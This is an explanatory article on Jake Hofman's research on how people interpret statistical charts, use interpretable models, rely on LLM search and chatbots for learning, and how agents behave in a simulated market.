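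The researchers recruited 2,400 people online and analysed the 1,743 who correctly answered that two standard boulders have an even chance. Those who saw confidence intervals would pay 80 Ice Dollars on average and thought they would win 86 per cent of the time. Those who saw prediction intervals would pay 50 and expected to win 67 per cent of the time. Describing both intervals in the caption narrowed the gap in price to 72 against 54.

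Both groups were willing to pay far too much. This may be partly because the slider for their answers started at 250, but it started there for everyone, so it cannot explain the difference between the groups.

A second experiment, with 1,830 people left after the same check, added two charts. One showed confidence intervals on an axis stretched to cover the range of individual slides. The other animated one random slide of each boulder at a time, so viewers could see how often the special boulder won. The average offers were 88 Ice Dollars with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the stretched axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation.

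Some participants instead saw a much better boulder, with a 76 per cent chance of winning. People who saw prediction intervals or the animation judged this chance about right, and their average estimate was 10 percentage points higher than for the weaker boulder. The difference was only 3 points among people who saw ordinary confidence intervals, many of whom already thought the weaker boulder was nearly certain to win.

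Hofman and colleagues also asked people to place 100 virtual balls on a scale to show where they expected 100 slides to end. All the groups got the averages about right, but people who had seen confidence intervals put the balls too close together. This is the best evidence that they overpaid because they mistook the precision of the average for the predictability of a single slide.

Prediction intervals have a drawback too. Without the sample size, a reader cannot tell from them whether a difference between two averages is real or due to chance. Someone setting policy for a large population may also care more about the average than about any one person. Hofman and his co-authors therefore plotted their own results both ways.

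Those participants were lay people playing an unfamiliar game, so the result might not hold for readers of scientific papers, most of whom have training in statistics. Zhang, Heck and four colleagues, including Hofman and Goldstein, tested this in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (2023), which reports three pre-registered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track academics. Participants saw the same findings with the uncertainty about the average, the variation between individuals, or both. Many of the experts who saw only the uncertainty about the average also significantly overestimated the effects. Showing both led to more accurate judgements, so authors can fix much of the problem by adding individual outcomes to the charts they already make.

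### When seeing inside a model does not help

Many researchers had assumed that people would use a predictive model more wisely if it was simple and they could see how it worked. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this with Hofman and Goldstein in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people. The paper appeared at a leading conference on human-computer interaction in 2021.

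Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a model fitted to real sales. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw a "clear" model, which showed how much each feature added to the price, and others saw a "black box", which showed only the prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction, so for nearly all of them only the presentation differed.

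In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people who adjusted its answers.

The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, to make the model err. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected the price less than people who could not, although seeing this might have been expected to help them spot the error. The evidence was weaker for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The groups did not differ significantly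 in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but people who could see how the model worked made larger errors about the actual price. People given no model priced that apartment more accurately than people given any version of the model.

New York prices are unfamiliar to most Americans, so the second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth. The main results were the same.

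In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, and then revised them. This allowed the researchers to measure the "weight of advice":

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. But people with clear models corrected the models' mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had looked at each apartment before the model's details distracted them.

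That comparison was between separate experiments, so something else could have caused the improvement. The fourth experiment tested the explanation by giving some people a note that pointed out apartments with unusual layouts. People with a clear model again corrected its mistakes less when they had no note, but the difference almost disappeared when they had one. This supports the idea that the extra detail had kept people from noticing the odd layout. The idea also fits a later, unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, in which people who saw all eight features and their weights did worst on ordinary apartments.

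The participants were lay people using a simple linear model, and professionals who work with the same model every day might learn to use its details well. In a tool for the public, however, warning people about unusual cases may help more than showing them how the model works. Knowing when to give that warning was easy in the experiment because the researchers had picked the unusual apartments themselves, but it would be difficult in practice.

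## What is he finding out about people who use AI?

In Hofman's experiments, people make decisions faster with an AI tool but rarely notice its mistakes unless something warns them. AI explanations of maths problems helped people solve similar problems on their own shortly afterwards. In a school experiment described in a paper he co-wrote, however, pupils learned less from using a chatbot than from taking notes. He has also found that a model's score on a standard test poorly predicts how well people do when they use that model.

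Most of these experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3.1-8b. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the older models' error rates are a poor guide to today's tools, though the way people check answers may have changed less. Hofman and most of his co-authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and has an interest in the results.

### Steroids, sneakers and a coach

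In December 2023 Hofman described his view of these tools in the Harvard Business Review with Goldstein and David Rothschild, an economist at the New York laboratory. Rothschild had been writing papers with Hofman since at least 2014 and co-wrote most of the work below. *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI* (Hofman, Goldstein and Rothschild, 2023) places AI tools on a spectrum from steroids, the least desirable, through sneakers to a coach.

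AI used like a steroid improves performance now but leaves the user worse off later. The article's example is a student who pastes a passage into ChatGPT, asks for a critique and hands in the result. The student finishes the homework in an instant but may never learn to write a critique. AI used like sneakers helps in the moment without this harm, just as Nike's carbon-soled shoes make runners 4 to 5 per cent faster. For example, an analyst with survey answers in 20 languages could use an LLM to translate and sort them, and still do the thinking. AI used like a coach leaves people better at the task after the session ends. An LLM could, for instance, set practice questions for someone studying for a professional certificate and comment on the answers.

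These are three different things in sport, but Hofman and colleagues point out that AI versions of them may be small variations on the same technology, so design can move a tool along the spectrum. A spell checker that silently fixed every word would be a kind of steroid, but most mark the word and show the correct spelling, so the writer can learn it. The setting also matters. Few people mind a banker using a calculator for compound interest, but most would object to giving one to a child who is learning to add. Hofman and colleagues also accept that society may let some skills fade, as it has with long division, but they warn businesses that workers with only one way to solve a problem are vulnerable.

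Researchers can tell whether an AI tool acts like a steroid or a coach only by testing people after they stop using it. Among Hofman's studies, only those on learning include such a test. His other experiments measure how well people do while they still have the AI.

### Faster decisions and missed mistakes

Microsoft and Google announced LLM-based search in early 2023, and Hofman's group soon tested how it affects decisions. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine they ran a delivery business in a city and needed a car. From each of five pairs of SUVs, participants picked the one they thought had more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly assigned some people to use an ordinary search engine and others to use a GPT-3.5-based tool that answered in sentences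 but could not hold a conversation.

People using the LLM took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using ordinary search. They made slightly fewer searches (1.9 compared with 2.5) but asked for more in each one, often the whole comparison at once. On the first four pairs, they were right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people using ordinary search, a difference that could easily be chance.

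The fifth pair of cars was chosen to test how people handled an LLM error. For the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for them to be folded down. That figure was far too small and made the roomier 4Runner look like the worse choice. Only 47 per cent of people using the LLM chose correctly, compared with 93 per cent of those using ordinary search.

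Of the 51 people using the LLM, 30 searched only once for the last pair. The tool gave 23 of them the wrong answer and seven the right one, and all 30 accepted what it gave them. The 11 people who made four or more searches all got correct figures and chose correctly. Nobody who saw the wrong figure checked it. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an AI system's wrong output. Both groups rated their results equally reliable, but the LLM users liked the experience much more, rating it 4.4 out of 5 against 3.1.

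Spatharioti and colleagues then tried using colour to fix the problem. An LLM writes one piece of text at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. In a second experiment, with 120 people, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given the measurement's main digits a probability of 50 per cent or less. One group saw only the red highlights, another also saw green on the more probable measurements, and a third saw plain text. The researchers had to use the older GPT-3 because they could not get probabilities from GPT-3.5.

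On the difficult pair, 26 per cent of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw only red highlighting and 58 per cent of those who saw both colours. The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to search again. Among people who began by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting made a useful follow-up search, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. On the easier pairs, where the figures were right, highlighting did not noticeably change accuracy.

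This was a good result for a simple design change, but more than four in ten people still chose wrongly. The researchers had also made sure the warnings would be useful by giving the model correct measurements for everything except the first search on the difficult pair, where it was likely to be both wrong and unsure. A confident wrong answer would get a green highlight, which could make people's choices worse. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to good warnings, but producing them is a separate technical problem. Hofman's earlier experiment on apartment prices had the same limitation. Participants also received a flat fee with no bonus for correct answers, so they had less reason to check than someone spending their own money on a car.

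Hofman has since studied how people react to mistakes they have noticed. AI systems can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, a pattern often called a "jagged frontier". A mistake on an easy task might damage trust more, since it makes the system look incompetent. Anthis, Cha and colleagues, including Hofman, tested this in a pre-registered experiment (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026). They had 577 people use an AI tool to make diagrams, and planted errors in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of its output, on either easier or harder diagrams.

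People who saw more errors used the AI less, as expected. But errors on easy diagrams did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The two kinds of error could still have different effects, and diagrams are only one kind of task. Still, if people judge a tool mainly by how often they see it fail, they will probably rely on it more as it improves, and may then be less ready for the mistakes that remain.

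### Does practising with AI help people learn?

The best evidence in Hofman's work for AI as a coach comes from *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). Harsh Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, led this pre-registered research, which appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI in education in 2025.

In the first experiment, about 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk practised two problems like those in the SAT, the American college entrance test. After a one-minute break, they answered two similar problems without help. The researchers varied two things about the practice, which made six groups. Some people had to try each problem before seeing the correct answer, while others saw the answer first. People also saw the answer either alone, with a standard GPT-4 explanation, or with an explanation from GPT-4 after the researchers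 had told it to use particular strategies.

One of those strategies was to make up convenient numbers. Suppose a problem asks for the average speed of someone who drives to a town at 40 miles an hour and returns by the same road at 60. Many people say 50, but a learner can check this by making up a distance, such as 120 miles. The trip out then takes three hours and the trip back takes two, so the driver covers 240 miles in five hours, an average of 48 miles an hour. A learner who remembers the strategy can use it on any problem of this kind.

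People who had seen GPT-4's explanations did better on the unassisted test than people who had seen only the answers. The explanations helped even people who read them before trying the problem, which surprised the researchers, but they helped more when people tried first. According to an education software company's summary, EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, people who tried first and then read an explanation had accuracy more than 10 per cent higher than people who saw the answer and explanation at the start. Trying first also helped people who saw no explanation, so part of its benefit did not depend on AI.

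The methods people used on the test suggest that they had learned something from the explanations. Of those who had read the standard explanation, 51 per cent used its strategy, as did 47 per cent of those who had read the customised one. Of those who had seen only answers, 72 per cent guessed or used some other method.

GPT-4's explanations of these problems were consistently correct, so the second experiment tested the effect of errors. Kumar and colleagues showed some people explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. These people learned less than those who saw correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the right answer. This is probably because the explanations still showed a correct method. Someone who reads that 240 divided by five is 46 can still learn to pick a convenient distance. An explanation with a wrong method might do much more harm.

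### Why other studies found harm

Later studies of AI and learning have been less encouraging. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students GPT-4 for maths practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved far more practice problems than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower on the exam that followed. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people who had worked with an AI assistant were more likely to give up on problems once they no longer had it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), however, found gains.

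Part of the explanation may be what each study compared AI with. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the comparison group saw only the correct answer, which is a poor way to learn. The Decoder's *From AI to A+* pointed out that no group read an ordinary textbook explanation. The result shows that an explanation is better than none, but not that people learn more from GPT-4 than from a book. The Turkish students without a chatbot had their notes and textbooks, which made them a harder group to outperform.

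The freedom to ask for answers probably matters more. Hofman's participants read an explanation the researchers had chosen, and half had to attempt the problem first. The Turkish students could ask the chatbot for the solution, and many did. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers, and students who used it did about as well on the exam as those without AI. This fits the sports analogy, since the same model acted like a steroid in one design and was roughly harmless in another.

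Hofman's participants waited one minute before the test, but the Turkish students also took their exam soon after practising, so the delay is a weaker explanation for this contrast. A short delay still limits what the maths result can show, because a coach is supposed to teach skills that last.

Hofman co-authored a study with a longer delay before testing. Kreijkes and colleagues (2025), in *Computers & Education*, had secondary-school pupils study history passages with an LLM, by taking notes, or with both, and tested them three days later. Pupils who took notes, with or without the LLM, understood and remembered the passages better than those who used the LLM alone. Yet most pupils preferred the LLM and thought it more helpful. In the maths experiment, people who read GPT-4's explanations were right to feel they had learned more, but the pupils' result is a reason for caution about relying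 on such impressions.

Together, these studies suggest that AI helps people learn when they still have to do the work themselves. The evidence for a lasting benefit is limited, because the maths participants were online workers who answered two multiple-choice questions drawn from only four types of problem.

### What a model's test score leaves out

Companies usually report how well a model does by itself on standard tests, called benchmarks. Hofman wanted to know how well people do on the same questions with the model's help. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested this with 396 questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. People answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The main analysis covers 650 people, who each earned $5 plus ten cents per correct answer.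 The published data contain 7,336 conversations, including some from pilot studies.

The usual way to score a model on MMLU is to make it reply with a single letter. These scores were a very poor guide to user-AI accuracy, the share of questions that people answered correctly after talking to the model. Across five sets of questions and two models, the score and user-AI accuracy differed by 21 percentage points on average. When the researchers let the model answer in its own words, the average gap fell to 10 points. Much of the apparent difference between benchmark scores and real use therefore came from an unrealistic scoring method, and using a better one takes little extra effort.

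The rest came from the conversations. When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points. When people used the models, its lead was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they first tried the question themselves. These smaller gaps might change a company's choice between a large model and a small one that runs on a phone.

People lowered GPT-4o's accuracy mainly by asking it a different question from the one they had been given. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up with a wrong answer, even though GPT-4o had been right in all 50 attempts when given the full question. GPT-4o gave the person the right answer in only 36 per cent of these conversations, no clear answer in 43 per cent, and a wrong answer in 21 per cent. In most of them, the person had not copied the question closely and had often left out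 something essential, such as a number in a maths problem.

People sometimes made up for Llama's weakness by noticing its mistakes or by asking in a way that led it to the right answer. People using Llama did better than the model alone on 44 per cent of questions and worse on 39 per cent, whereas with GPT-4o they did better on only 15 per cent and worse on 57 per cent. AI also helped people far more often than it hurt them. After using a chatbot, they corrected 54 per cent of the answers they had first got wrong alone, and changed only 10 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones.

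Running such studies for every new model would be expensive, so the researchers tried to simulate the people. They gave GPT-4o a question and told it to act as a user who wanted the answer. Without training, this simulated user rarely made human mistakes, so far too many questions had perfect scores. They then trained it on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The correlation between simulated and real accuracy, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for those with Llama.

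That is a large improvement over the untrained version, but a fairer comparison is with the simpler method of letting the model answer alone in its own words, which had a correlation of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. The trained simulator was therefore clearly better for GPT-4o, the stronger model, and only slightly better for Llama. It is unknown whether the simulator would work for newer models or for tasks other than multiple-choice questions. Participants were also answering questions that someone else had chosen, and people may explain a problem more fully when it is their own.

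### Agents that buy and sell

Hofman's recent work also covers AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf. He is one of ten Microsoft researchers who wrote *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI's largest economic effect will come from making it easier for consumers and businesses to communicate, rather than from speeding up existing tasks. Today, someone who needs a plumber might describe the leak to three firms and compare their quotes. In the future the paper describes, the customer's assistant agent would deal directly with the firms' service agents.

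A central question is which AI agents will be able to communicate with each other. Large companies could keep agents inside "walled gardens", where an assistant deals only with approved businesses, or common technical standards could create an open web where any agent can reach any other. Rothschild and colleagues argue that this choice will determine how widely AI spreads economic opportunity. They also expect agents to change advertising, since businesses may need to market to a customer's agent as well as to the customer. They base these predictions on argument rather than experiment.

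In November 2025, Microsoft announced a simulated market that can test some of these ideas. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal, Hofman and 22 others, describes how LLM agents for customers search it for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Because the customers and businesses are synthetic, the researchers know the best deal for each customer and can measure how close the agents get. The best models came close to the ideal outcome, but only when the search step reliably found the right businesses. Results became much worse as the number of options grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Businesses in such a market would compete on speed, and customers would get worse deals. The car buyers who accepted the first answer from their search tool behaved similarly,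 though the causes may be quite different.

Eight of the ten people who wrote the 2025 essay returned to the economics of AI in May 2026 with *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, Microsoft published its 2025 New Future of Work report, an annual review of research on how technology is changing work. Hofman was an editor of the report and had contributed to the two previous editions.
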